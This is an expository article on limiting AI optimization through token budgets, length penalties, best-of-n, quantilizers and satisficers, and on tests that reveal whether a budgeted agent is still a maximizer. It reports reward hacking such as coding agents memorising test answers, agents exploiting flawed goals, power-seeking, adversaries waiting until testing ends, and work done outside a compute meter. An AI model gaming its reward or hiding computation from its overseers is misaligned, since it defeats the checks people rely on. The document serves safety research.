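| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23% | 50.28% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38% | 49.11% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41% | 48.33% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64% | 47.05% |

During training with LACONIC, the average answer length settled near each budget. The evaluation used different problems and allowed answers of up to about 32,000 tokens. The model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 1,556 on MATH, a standard problem set, but 3,976 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. A budget on average length holds only for the mix of tasks the designer enforces it on. LACONIC works only through training, so it does not stop the model from writing more on harder tasks.

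The table also gives four points on a trade-off curve. Between 1,643 and 2,410 tokens, pass@1 rises by about 0.27 percentage points per 100 tokens. Between 2,410 and 2,462 it rises more than eight times as fast, so the curve does not look concave. But about three quarters of that last rise comes from the AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the rise may well be noise. A designer can't tell from measurements this rough whether the curve has a dip whose points a penalty would not select.

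To test what the self-adjusting multiplier contributes, Liu and colleagues also trained the model with fixed multipliers and a budget of 1,000 tokens, and ran into the calibration dilemma. With λ at 0.001, the model averaged 3,396 tokens, hardly fewer than with no length cost. At 0.01, it averaged 2,897. At 0.05, it averaged 1,528, but its pass@1 fell to 41.53%, compared with 47.05% for LACONIC at a similar length.

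With only three widely spaced fixed values tested, a value between 0.01 and 0.05 might have done better. Still, the result suggests that the order of events in training matters. Unlike an ideal maximizer, whose choice depends only on the current penalty, a model in training is also shaped by the penalties it faced earlier.

The method also worked on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model averaged 1,096 tokens and had a pass@1 of 52.23%, compared with 2,042 tokens and 55.00% after ordinary GRPO training.

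When every token was penalized, the drift toward extremely short answers was most severe in Qwen-Math-1.5B, which had a budget of 550 tokens. Its accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8%, and its average answer shrank to fewer than 10 tokens.

Both models that Liu and colleagues trained this way later recovered, at least partly. The update rule would lead us to expect this, because λ falls whenever answers are shorter than the budget. DeepScaleR-1.5B, with a budget of 1,500, ended with a pass@1 of 47.37% at 3,281 tokens, compared with 48.33% at 2,119 tokens for LACONIC. For Qwen-Math-1.5B, final results were almost the same under both costs. A fixed penalty would not have decreased after the collapse, so the models would have had less chance to recover.

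### Three problems in one budget

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model under a token limit with no length penalty. The model receives three problems in one prompt and has to solve them all within 5,120 tokens. It earns a reward for the share of problems it solves and a smaller one for formatting its answers correctly. If it writes too much about the first problem, it may run out of tokens before it finishes the third and lose reward.

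Yang and colleagues trained two models in this way and tested them on one problem at a time, with a maximum of 32,768 tokens. On five sets of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used 40% to 63% fewer tokens than before. Its accuracy rose on three sets and fell on two. A model with 4 billion parameters used 16% to 32% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose on all five. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 70.0% to 83.3%, or four more problems out of 30.

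The models learned to be more concise, but they exceeded the budget after training. The 5,120-token budget allowed about 1,700 tokens per problem, yet the larger model averaged 17,498 on the 2025 AIME. Giving a model several problems at once shortens its answers further but lowers its accuracy. With five AIME problems in one prompt, the smaller model used 930 tokens per problem instead of 3,173, and it solved 16.7% of the problems instead of 33.3%.

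Yang and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the reward, equal to the answer's length divided by the maximum length. They gave accuracy a weight of 2 and format and length weights of 1 each, then raised the accuracy weight to 5 in another experiment. Training collapsed both times. The model learned to write as little as possible, and its accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that hard constraints "fundamentally outperform soft penalties" for controlling the length of reasoning.

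### Penalties that did train

Two weightings of one penalty are thin evidence for such a general claim, and other researchers have trained models successfully with penalties. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, end each prompt with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, which they vary between 100 and 4,000 during training. The reward is

(1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 · |target length − actual length|

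A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7 whether it is too long or too short, so the reward doesn't push the model to keep shortening its answers.

On mathematics problems, the average length of the trained model's answers came within about 3% of the target. Individual answers missed the target by more, with a root-mean-square error of 18%, because overly long answers and overly short ones offset each other in the average. Further training reduced the root-mean-square error to 10%. On tests in other subjects, the average length was 20% to 40% off target.

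Another version of the method, L1-Max, treats the number in the prompt as a maximum. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it uses exactly the maximum, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length.

Aggarwal and Welleck compared their models with a method called budget forcing, which cuts off a model's reasoning at the token limit and prompts the model to continue if it stops early. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, their models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate. Budget forcing often interrupts a model in the middle of its reasoning, while a model trained with limits can plan an answer that fits.

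The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how Naver, a South Korean technology company, used both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards to train a reasoning model. The prompts set a maximum of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 thinking tokens. Naver trained the model for about 300 steps to match the stated number and then for about 100 steps to use fewer tokens where possible. Naver wanted to make an expensive model more practical to deploy. The model learns to follow these limits but may exceed them, so a developer who needs a firm limit still has to stop the model when it reaches the limit.

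Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize only correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

1 − α · f

where f lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the answer is long compared with the model's other correct answers to the same question. The designer chooses α, which must be less than 1. Even the longest correct answer therefore earns more than any wrong one.

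Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealized setting, the best model under this reward still answers every question correctly. In theory, this removes one half of the calibration dilemma, because no permitted value of α makes giving up worthwhile. The reward also differs from an ordinary computation penalty because it does not penalize tokens used on a wrong answer.

In practice, accuracy fell when α was large. With α at 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. With α at 0.2, its answers on the AIME shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. The loss was larger at 0.4, the highest value Arora and Zanette tried. They suggest that the answers shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

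Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, want the model to be brief on easy problems without cutting short its work on hard ones. A wrong answer again earns 0, while a correct answer of L tokens earns

1 + α/√L

If α is 4, cutting 100 tokens from a 400-token answer raises its reward by about 0.031, while cutting 100 tokens from a 10,000-token answer raises its reward by only 0.0002. The model therefore gains much more from brevity on problems that need few tokens than on those that need many.

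With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to grade-school problems shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, while its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On the AIME, its answers shrank from 12,816 tokens to 9,056 with about the same accuracy. This result may satisfy a designer who wants to save money. But the reward penalizes each extra token less as the answer gets longer, and a designer who worries about what a long search might find would prefer a reward that penalizes each extra token more.

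Ling and colleagues' results also show that a model's response to a penalty can be irregular. On the grade-school problems, the model averaged 182 tokens with α at 3, 218 at 4 and 291 at 5, even though a higher α gives a larger bonus for short answers. A designer searching for the right α by bisection could easily adjust it in the wrong direction. Accuracy on the AIME was also irregular. It stayed close to 55% up to an α of 5, then fell to 50.7% at 8 and 42.3% at 10.

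For a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, the main results table uses α = 5 for two tests and α = 2 for the third. Accuracy on the third test was 85.1% at α = 2 but 81.9% at α = 5, so no single setting achieved all the results in the table.

### Why some penalties collapse

Arora and Zanette traced one collapse to the training method. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly every time, so its scores differ only because of the length penalty. If the scores are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, their average is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer is α/2 above the average. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation, which gives

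(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

The result is about 1.73 for every value of α, so on such questions a tiny penalty pushes the model toward short answers as strongly as a large one. When Arora and Zanette included the division in their training method, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it, so they left it out of their final method. Ling and colleagues stopped using GRPO for the same reason, after finding that answers shortened very quickly.

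This may also explain what happened to Liu and colleagues' models when every token was penalized. When the answers to a question are all correct or all wrong, only length separates their scores, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a small penalty. LACONIC avoids this for answers within the budget because their length penalty is always zero. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. It may not apply to the collapse Yang and colleagues reported, because the formula they give for their training method subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

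Yang and colleagues' reward suggests another explanation. A very short guess in the correct format earns about 1 point and loses almost nothing for length. An answer of the maximum length loses the 1 point it earns for correct format, so only accuracy adds to its score. In the experiment with a weight of 2 on accuracy, such answers score 2p on average, where p is the share of problems they solve. They beat guessing only if they solve more than half of the problems, or more than a fifth when the weight is 5.

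The model may have started below these levels, because it had not yet learned to fit three problems into 5,120 tokens. On three of the test sets, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 3,900 to 5,400 tokens per problem when given three at once, more than twice what the budget allowed. If most of its early answers ran out of tokens, guessing was the better policy then. A lower penalty, or one introduced after the model had learned to stay within the budget, might not have caused a collapse.

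The penalties in these studies differ in what they charge for:

| Method | What the model pays for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, explicit penalty | Every token | Accuracy fell to zero |
| Liu and colleagues, linear cost | Every token, with a self-adjusting multiplier | Early collapse, then recovery |
| Liu and colleagues, LACONIC | Tokens over the budget, with a self-adjusting multiplier | Stable training |
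| Aggarwal and Welleck, exact target | Distance from the target length | Stable training |
| Arora and Zanette | Relative length of correct answers | Stable training, except when dividing by the standard deviation |
| Ling and colleagues | Length of correct answers | Stable training, except with GRPO |

The size of the per-token penalty does not seem to explain why some methods collapsed. If the maximum length in Yang and colleagues' penalty was 5,120 tokens, each token in their first experiment lowered the reward by about 0.0003 times the reward for solving one problem. Aggarwal and Welleck subtracted the same amount for each token of distance from the target length, and their training did not collapse. However, their model gained nothing by writing less than the target, while Yang and colleagues' model always gained by writing less.

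The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Yang and colleagues draw. Penalizing every token, the simplest computation penalty, can make training unstable, at least for small models working on mathematics. Training has gone well with penalties that give short wrong answers little or no advantage.

Liu and colleagues ran several of these methods on DeepScaleR-1.5B, which allows a more direct comparison. They included ThinkPrune, which uses no length penalty but lowers the maximum length of an answer in stages:

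| Method | Pass@1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, exact target | 44.56% | 3,904 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, maximum | 45.42% | 2,231 |
| Arora and Zanette | 47.19% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| Liu and colleagues, LACONIC | 50.28% | 2,462 |

ThinkPrune beat all three fixed penalties on accuracy, which gives some support for hard limits. But LACONIC, which combines a penalty with a maximum length, did slightly better. Liu and colleagues were also comparing their own method with its rivals, and in this field each team's method tends to come out best in that team's comparison.

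### Lowering the budget until accuracy suffers

A designer who cares about accuracy may not know what token budget to set. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, therefore minimize length while keeping accuracy above a chosen level. The multiplier then sets the penalty for falling below that level, instead of the penalty for using tokens.

This multiplier could adjust gradually, as it does in LACONIC, but Gao and colleagues found that impractical because it requires carefully tuned step sizes and long training. Their method, PALU, optimizes only for shorter responses when accuracy is high enough and ignores length when accuracy is too low.

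PALU gives each question its own token budget, which starts at 16,000, and cuts off any answer that reaches it. The model writes eight answers to each question on every pass through the training data. If at least seven of the eight answers from the previous pass were correct (the threshold is 80%), PALU lowers the question's budget. Otherwise it resets the budget to 16,000 tokens.

In the main experiment, PALU reduces the token budget by the difference in length between the longest correct answer and the median one. If the longest has 3,000 tokens and the median 2,000, the budget falls by 1,000. The cut is larger when correct answers vary widely in length, because the model can evidently solve the problem with fewer tokens, and smaller when they are all about the same length. In Gao and colleagues' tests, smaller reductions preserved accuracy better but shortened the answers less.

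After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 3,537 tokens per answer over five sets of problems, down from 10,280, and its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. Gao and colleagues compared this method with a dozen others, but not with the same training at a constant 16,000-token budget, so some of the improvement in accuracy may come from the additional training rather than the falling budget. In the same comparison, a length penalty developed for the Kimi 1.5 model shortened answers to 4,050 tokens but lowered accuracy to 35.0%.

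Gao and colleagues also trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, logic and science questions. They compared PALU with a maximum length that fell in stages from 16,000 tokens to 8,000, and with a penalty on answers over 8,000 tokens. On the smallest model, both alternatives shortened the mathematics and logic answers but had little effect on the science answers, because those already averaged only about 6,500 tokens. PALU shortened the answers in all three subjects because it kept lowering the budget until it constrained them.

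The method relies on correct answers varying in length. If they all had the same length, cutting the budget by one token could make every answer fail. Gao and colleagues found that the longest correct answers to a question were typically two or three times as long as the shortest. They do not claim that a model trained with PALU will stay concise on kinds of problems it has not seen in training.

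PALU's rule makes sense for saving tokens, but it is a poor way to make a model safer by limiting its search. Whenever the model fails a question too often, the rule restores the full 16,000-token limit. The questions the model finds hardest therefore get the loosest limits, and on those questions a long search is most likely to find an unusual way to score.

### What shorter reasoning leaves out

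Some of the studies separately examined which parts of its reasoning a model drops, which measurements of length do not show. Yang and colleagues found that their original model often interrupted correct reasoning to check its work, sometimes for thousands of tokens. After training, it usually went straight to the answer. On one problem about complex numbers, the original model wrote 32,677 tokens and ended in meaningless strings of characters, while the trained model solved it in 2,692 tokens.

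Aggarwal and Welleck counted words that suggest different kinds of reasoning and found that those associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512. On easy problems, Ling and colleagues' trained model usually left out its separate thinking section entirely. It included the section in only 26 of its 1,319 answers to grade-school problems, but in all 30 of its answers to the AIME.

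These models may check their work less without being milder optimizers, because each still earns its main reward for a correct answer. A model may have learned only that another check is unlikely to change the answer, as an agent that weighs the value of each computation would. Less checking may seem milder because a standard example of excessive optimization is an agent that keeps checking whether it has really painted a car pink.

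The problems also give the models little opportunity to do harm. On a mathematics test with a known answer, a model scores well by giving the answer the designer wants. A token limit could make a model less likely to find a harmful plan only on tasks where such a plan scores well, such as the programming tasks in which coding agents passed the visible tests by using a table of memorized answers.

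## Checking whether an agent that keeps to its budget is still a maximizer

A model trained to answer in 2,000 tokens instead of 5,000 may still choose the highest-scoring answer it can reach in 2,000. Similarly, any compute budget changes which options an agent can reach, but the agent still picks the one with the highest expected utility. Whether the budget makes the agent safer depends on which options the budget removes.

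### The best program a machine can run

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed an agent of this kind as the ideal for AI research. No perfect maximizer can exist in an interesting environment, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that aims at perfect play may find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Their alternative, bounded optimality, takes the machine as given and looks for the program that does best on it:

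best program = the program l, among all those machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here V is the expected utility when M runs l in environment E. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules, and any program that does is bounded-optimal.

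Two of their theorems cover a compute budget and a computation penalty. An agent has several procedures for making a decision, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward of acting on its advice. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty of c per second, it runs the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs the second procedure, and with a penalty of 0.05 per second, it runs the third. In both cases the program maximizes a score. The deadline limits which procedures it can choose, and the penalty changes their scores.

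The best program doesn't have to do any maximizing itself. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem, and the program may not represent it at all. On a small machine, the best program may be a rule of thumb. But if the utility function has a flaw, the best program is the one that exploits it most, however simple. The coding agent's lookup table of memorized test inputs, for example, exploits a flaw with almost no search.

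### Extreme plans that are easy to find

A budget protects people from a harmful plan only if finding the plan takes more computation than the budget allows. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which finding a harmful plan may take very little computation. Someone directs a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips and to accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. The system would accept this plan because it is almost certain to produce at least 1,234,567.

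A search that tries short programs first can find an extreme plan before a limited one because the extreme plan is simpler. For example, a program that makes paperclips forever needs only a loop, while one that makes 1,234,567 paperclips and stops also needs a counter and a stopping rule.

The amount of computation behind a decision is also a poor guide to the size of its effects. Ordering a billion paperclips from a factory takes about as much computation as ordering a thousand, since only the quantity on the order form changes.

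A budget also gives the agent little reason to pass over the best plan it has found. Arbital points out that at many steps in an agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranking solution is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. An agent that has already scored 20 plans saves no compute by choosing the fifth best.

### When a budget does limit the risk

Budgets look much better if computation means drawing plans at random from a distribution that is mostly safe. Suppose an agent draws n plans independently, scores them and carries out the best. Let p be the probability that a single draw produces a harmful plan. The agent can carry out a harmful plan only if it draws one, and the probability that it draws at least one is

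1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If one plan in a million is harmful and the agent draws 100, the risk that it picks a harmful plan is at most one in 10,000. This is true even if the agent's utility function ranks the harmful plan above all others, so the designer doesn't have to know what is wrong with the function.

Developers use the same procedure with language models and call it "best-of-n". The model writes n answers, and a reward model picks one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that this makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the original model.

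The protection weakens quickly as the number of draws grows. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats best-of-n as drawing n random ranks between 0 and 1 and returning the plan with the highest rank. Under this model, the best of 10 draws falls in the top 1% of plans by score (p = 0.01) in 9.6% of runs, just under the bound of 10%. With 100 draws, it does so in 63% of runs, and the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

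For random draws, a compute budget also limits divergence, the measure of how far a model's answers have moved from where they started. The divergence of best-of-n is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.4 for 10 draws and 3.6 for 100. With other kinds of computation there is no such formula.

An average budget works as well as a per-run budget here. If an agent averages m draws, it draws mp harmful plans per run on average, so the probability that it carries one out is at most mp. But the risk adds up over many runs. An agent that draws 100 plans for each of 10,000 tasks makes a million draws. If one plan in a million is harmful, the probability that it draws at least one harmful plan is 63%.

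The bound applies to useful plans too. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, an agent with 100 draws has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. A budget on random draws therefore suits tasks in which good plans are common and harmful ones are rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a similar reason for pessimism about limited optimization. It says that the limit will probably reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all of the agent's planning, and that the method is unlikely to be worth this loss.

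### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to the maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the plans in a distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

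With q = 0.1, the quantilizer discards the lower nine tenths of the distribution, so each remaining plan becomes 10 times as likely. In general, a plan with original probability p has a probability of at most

p/q

as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves. This matches the np bound when n = 1/q. The quantilizer makes better use of the same allowance, as the following figures for plans worth between 0 and 1 show:

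| Method | Average value of chosen plan | Chosen plan in top 1% | Chosen plan in top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 draws | 0.909 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% | 1% |
| Best of 100 draws | 0.990 | 63% | 9.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.995 | 100% | 10% |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives the best plans 10 times their original probability until the total reaches 1, and gives the other plans zero probability. No method that multiplies every plan's probability by at most 10 can beat it.

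Carey's version of the quantilizer's guarantee covers harm that the utility function leaves out. Suppose plans from the original distribution do hidden harm of at most k on average. The quantilizer makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely, so its average hidden harm is at most k/q. For plans worth between 0 and 1, its true performance is therefore at least

(1 − q/2) − k/q

If k is 0.005, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is guaranteed at least 0.90. With q = 0.01, it is guaranteed only 0.495, the same as picking a plan at random. *When to use quantilization* describes how varying q gives the best available trade-offs between score and guaranteed safety.

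The guarantee holds when the part the utility function leaves out can make a plan far worse than its score but only slightly better. If the missing part can make a plan far better and has a known worst case, Carey shows that either imitation or outright maximization offers a better guarantee. If its effect has no limit in either direction, only imitation offers any guarantee.

How well quantilizing works also depends on the original distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apple. Taylor and colleagues call finding a suitable distribution the main problem with quantilizers, because a random plan from it must be safe and a random plan from its top 1% must be good enough to do the job. Plans copied from people may be safe enough, but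 they may include none that solves a problem people have failed to solve.

A quantilizer also still works toward its goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that agents tend to seek power when their decision rules are "retargetable", meaning that a designer can redirect their choices by changing a parameter such as the utility function. Its results include quantilization. Choosing randomly among the top plans offers little protection if most of them involve gaining power.

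### When something guides the search

The np bound fails if the agent can tell when it is getting closer to a harmful plan. Suppose a plan has six steps with ten options each, so there are a million possible plans, and one of them is harmful. Without that feedback, an agent that draws 60 complete plans at random has at most a 0.006% chance of finding the harmful one.

Now suppose the agent can score unfinished plans, and each step of the harmful plan raises the score more than the other nine options do. The agent tries all ten options for the first step, keeps the best, and does the same for each of the other five steps. It is certain to find the harmful plan after 60 evaluations.

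Quantilizing each step separately does not help, because picking from the top tenth of ten options means picking the best one, and the agent still arrives at the harmful plan. Over six steps, a quantilizer that works this way can make a plan up to 1/q⁶ times as likely, which is a million times for q = 0.1. To keep the original bound, it has to quantilize over complete plans.

A language model's chain of thought is closer to the guided search than to the random one, because each line builds on earlier lines and the model can drop an approach that isn't working. The np bound therefore doesn't apply to a budget of 10,000 tokens, although it does apply to a limit on the number of separate answers. Even then, p depends on the model that writes the answers, and it is large if training has already made exploits common in them.

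An agent that edits the plans it draws can lose the guarantee altogether. Carey proves that if a method ever chooses a plan with zero probability in the original distribution, the hidden harm it may do has no limit, because the distribution contains no evidence about such plans. This affects some methods that look cautious, such as picking the single plan with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human demonstrations. When plans can vary continuously, any one plan has zero probability, so an agent using this method has no guarantee.

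Another approach is to remove some of the guidance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes myopic training, in which outcomes beyond a short horizon don't affect how training adjusts the agent. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with rewards for steps an overseer approves of, avoided multi-step reward hacks. The agent may use as much computation as before, but it gets no reward for setting up a hack that succeeds later.

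### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon's satisficing agents deliberate until they find a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". Such an agent doesn't need the best plan, but it has no reason to prefer a modest acceptable plan to an extreme one, so the result depends on which it finds first. If it draws plans at random from a safe distribution, it is a quantilizer, because each acceptable plan's chance of ending the search is the same on every draw. If it tries short programs first, it may accept one that makes paperclips forever.

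Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an agent able to modify itself has an especially easy way to meet its threshold, which is to become a maximizer. A maximizer's decisions lead to at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, so if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would meet its threshold, turning itself into a maximizer would meet it too. If rewriting itself is simpler than working out the strategy, a limit on computation makes this shortcut more attractive.

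He also credits a commenter with an example in which the satisficer has to change to meet her target. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for the 10 and expect an average of 9.

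Other commenters objected that Sally could choose her whole strategy in advance. If she commits to refusing the first offer, she expects 9 paperclips and can remain a satisficer. Some also objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable act, so nothing rules it out.

A satisficer is usually indifferent to becoming a maximizer, so saying it "wants" to become one is too strong. But its definition leaves open what it does when it is indifferent, which is a serious weakness in a safety measure. Arbital describes satisficing as consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking and also of others. A quantilizer does better because, if rewriting itself as a maximizer is rare in the original distribution, it remains rare among the quantilizer's choices.

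A limit can also fail if the designer puts it in the wrong place. One commenter compared an agent that caps its expected number of paperclips at 9 with an agent that caps the number in each outcome at 9 and then takes the average. The first gives its highest score to a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. The second gives the gamble almost no value, but it is still a maximizer with a bounded utility function, so it will take extreme measures to be certain of getting nine paperclips.

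### Maximizing net utility while searching mildly

A defender of computation penalties can accept that the penalized agent is a maximizer, since maximizing net utility leads it to stop at a good-enough plan. The agent also has less reason than a satisficer to rewrite its decision rule, because it already does what is best by its own standards.

This defense works surprisingly well in the search problem. With a penalty of 0.005 per draw, the agent accepts the first plan worth at least 0.9, and all plans above that threshold are equally likely to come first. The agent is therefore a quantilizer with q = 0.1, even though it was not instructed to choose at random.

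The penalty c per draw also has a safety interpretation. An agent that accepts the top fraction q of plans makes 1/q draws on average, so its net payoff is the average value of the plan it accepts minus c/q. The quantilizer's guarantee is the same expression with c replaced by k, the average hidden harm of a random plan. If k is 0.005, a penalty of 0.005 per draw therefore gives the designer the best guarantee available. This suggests a way to set the penalty, though the designer would have to estimate harm that the utility function leaves out.

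Unlike a quantilizer's q, which is fixed, this agent's q depends on the stakes. If plans become 100 times as valuable, q falls to 0.01. This q still gives the best guarantee if the hidden harm stays the same, but if the harm also grows a hundredfold, the penalty on computation has to grow too.

The agent also maximizes over search methods. Suppose it learns of a guided method that reliably finds a plan worth 0.99 and uses as much computation as five random draws. The agent switches to this method because its net value is 0.965, compared with 0.90 for drawing at random. It now uses half as much computation and chooses a plan from the top 1% every time. A penalty rewards the agent for finding more efficient methods, which are often the ones that break the np bound. The defense is therefore most convincing when the designer sets the search method and the agent can't change it.

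### What a reviewer can test

A reviewer who watches an agent only under its normal budget can't tell whether it is mild or merely weak. It is more informative to change the conditions and see whether extreme plans become more common. In the search problem, three agents that start out almost identical respond very differently. The figures give the share of runs in which each chooses a plan from the top 1%:

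| Change | Budget of 10 draws per run | Penalty of 0.005 per unit | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten times as much computation allowed | 63% | 10% | 10% |
| Plans worth 100 times as much | 9.6% | 100% | 10% |
| Each draw takes a hundredth of the computation | Almost 100% | 100% | 10% |

Raising the budget reveals that the agent with a compute cap is still a maximizer, but it doesn't reveal this about the agent with a computation penalty, which was already using as much computation as its objective favored. To show that this second agent is a maximizer, the reviewer has to increase the reward for better results, reduce the penalty per unit of computation, or make the search more efficient.

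In a simpler test, the reviewer gives the agent 100 plans with their scores attached, so the agent doesn't have to search and choosing takes almost no computation. The capped agent and the penalized agent both take the highest-scoring plan, while the quantilizer picks one of the top ten at random. An agent that always takes the top plan is a maximizer, and any mildness it showed before came from the difficulty of searching.

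The reviewer can test guidance similarly, by giving the agent a hint toward an exploit or by putting the exploit first among the plans it considers. If the agent avoided the exploit only because it was hard to find, it will now use it.

These tests need a task whose goal has a known flaw that the agent can exploit. Taylor and colleagues suggest building environments like classic Atari games, with glitches that a clever sequence of actions can exploit. A good method would score well without using the glitches. A reviewer could also make some glitches harder to find than others, to learn how large a budget the agent needs before it starts to exploit them.

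Carey built three environments with flawed goals. In the first, a car earned reward for being far to the right rather than for reaching the finish line, so a trained maximizer parked on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the maximizers scored well on the flawed goal but badly on the true one.

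Carey trained the quantilizers on the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the maximizers on true performance in every environment. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for Pinball, which was not the task on which they did best. Carey's quantilizers only approximated the ideal, because they learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

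The np bound provides a numerical check on guidance. Suppose an agent making a single attempt uses a known exploit in one of 1,000 runs. If it makes 20 independent attempts and keeps the best, it should use the exploit in at most 2% of runs. If it uses the exploit in 15%, the attempts are not independent draws from the original distribution, and the reviewer can't rely on the bound.

Showing that an exploit is rare takes many runs. If a reviewer sees no exploits in 3,000 single attempts, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. But if an agent makes 100 attempts per task, the upper bound on the chance of at least one exploit per task is about 10%, which is weak assurance if the exploit could do serious damage.

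Some failures may not appear in tests. *Embedded Agency* discusses four forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. The four forms appear at roughly successive levels of optimization. In the last, the adversarial form, another agent or part of the system itself manipulates the measure. An adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over, and one produced by the system's own search appears only when that search is powerful enough. A reviewer should therefore test the agent with larger budgets and better guidance than it will have in use, in an environment where an exploit can do no damage.

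## Counting the computation that the agent uses, delegates or causes

A compute budget or a computation penalty affects only metered computation, which is the computation that the designer's meter counts. In the search problem, metering was simple because the agent only drew plans and every draw counted. A real agent also carries out its plans, calls other programs and stores results for later. If it can get work done that the meter doesn't count, it can stay within its budget, or incur almost no penalty, while a very thorough search runs elsewhere.

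### Deliberation and execution

Deliberation is the computation an agent uses to choose a plan, and execution is the computation it uses to carry the plan out. A designer who wants a mild agent wants to limit deliberation, but Kinniment, in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, expects that a real penalty would cover both because they are hard to separate. For example, a coding agent may write a draft program, run it, and use the result to rewrite it. Running the draft is then part of both execution and deliberation.

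Kinniment points out that charging for the computation used to carry out a plan, as well as for deliberation, changes which plans the agent chooses and how hard it searches. In the search problem, let one unit be the computation in one draw. Suppose half of all plans take no computation to carry out, the other half take 40 units, and values in both halves are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 0.005 per unit on deliberation alone, the agent makes 10 draws on average and accepts the first plan worth at least 0.9, regardless of how much computation that plan takes to carry out.

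If the penalty also covers execution, carrying out a slow plan costs 0.2, so even the best slow plan has a net value of only 0.8. Only fast plans can now improve on a good one, which halves the expected gain from another draw:

½ · (1 − u)²/2

This equals 0.005 when u is about 0.86. The agent therefore accepts the first fast plan worth at least 0.86 and never uses a slow one. Half of its draws are now useless, so penalizing more of its computation makes it search longer, with about 14 draws on average instead of 10.

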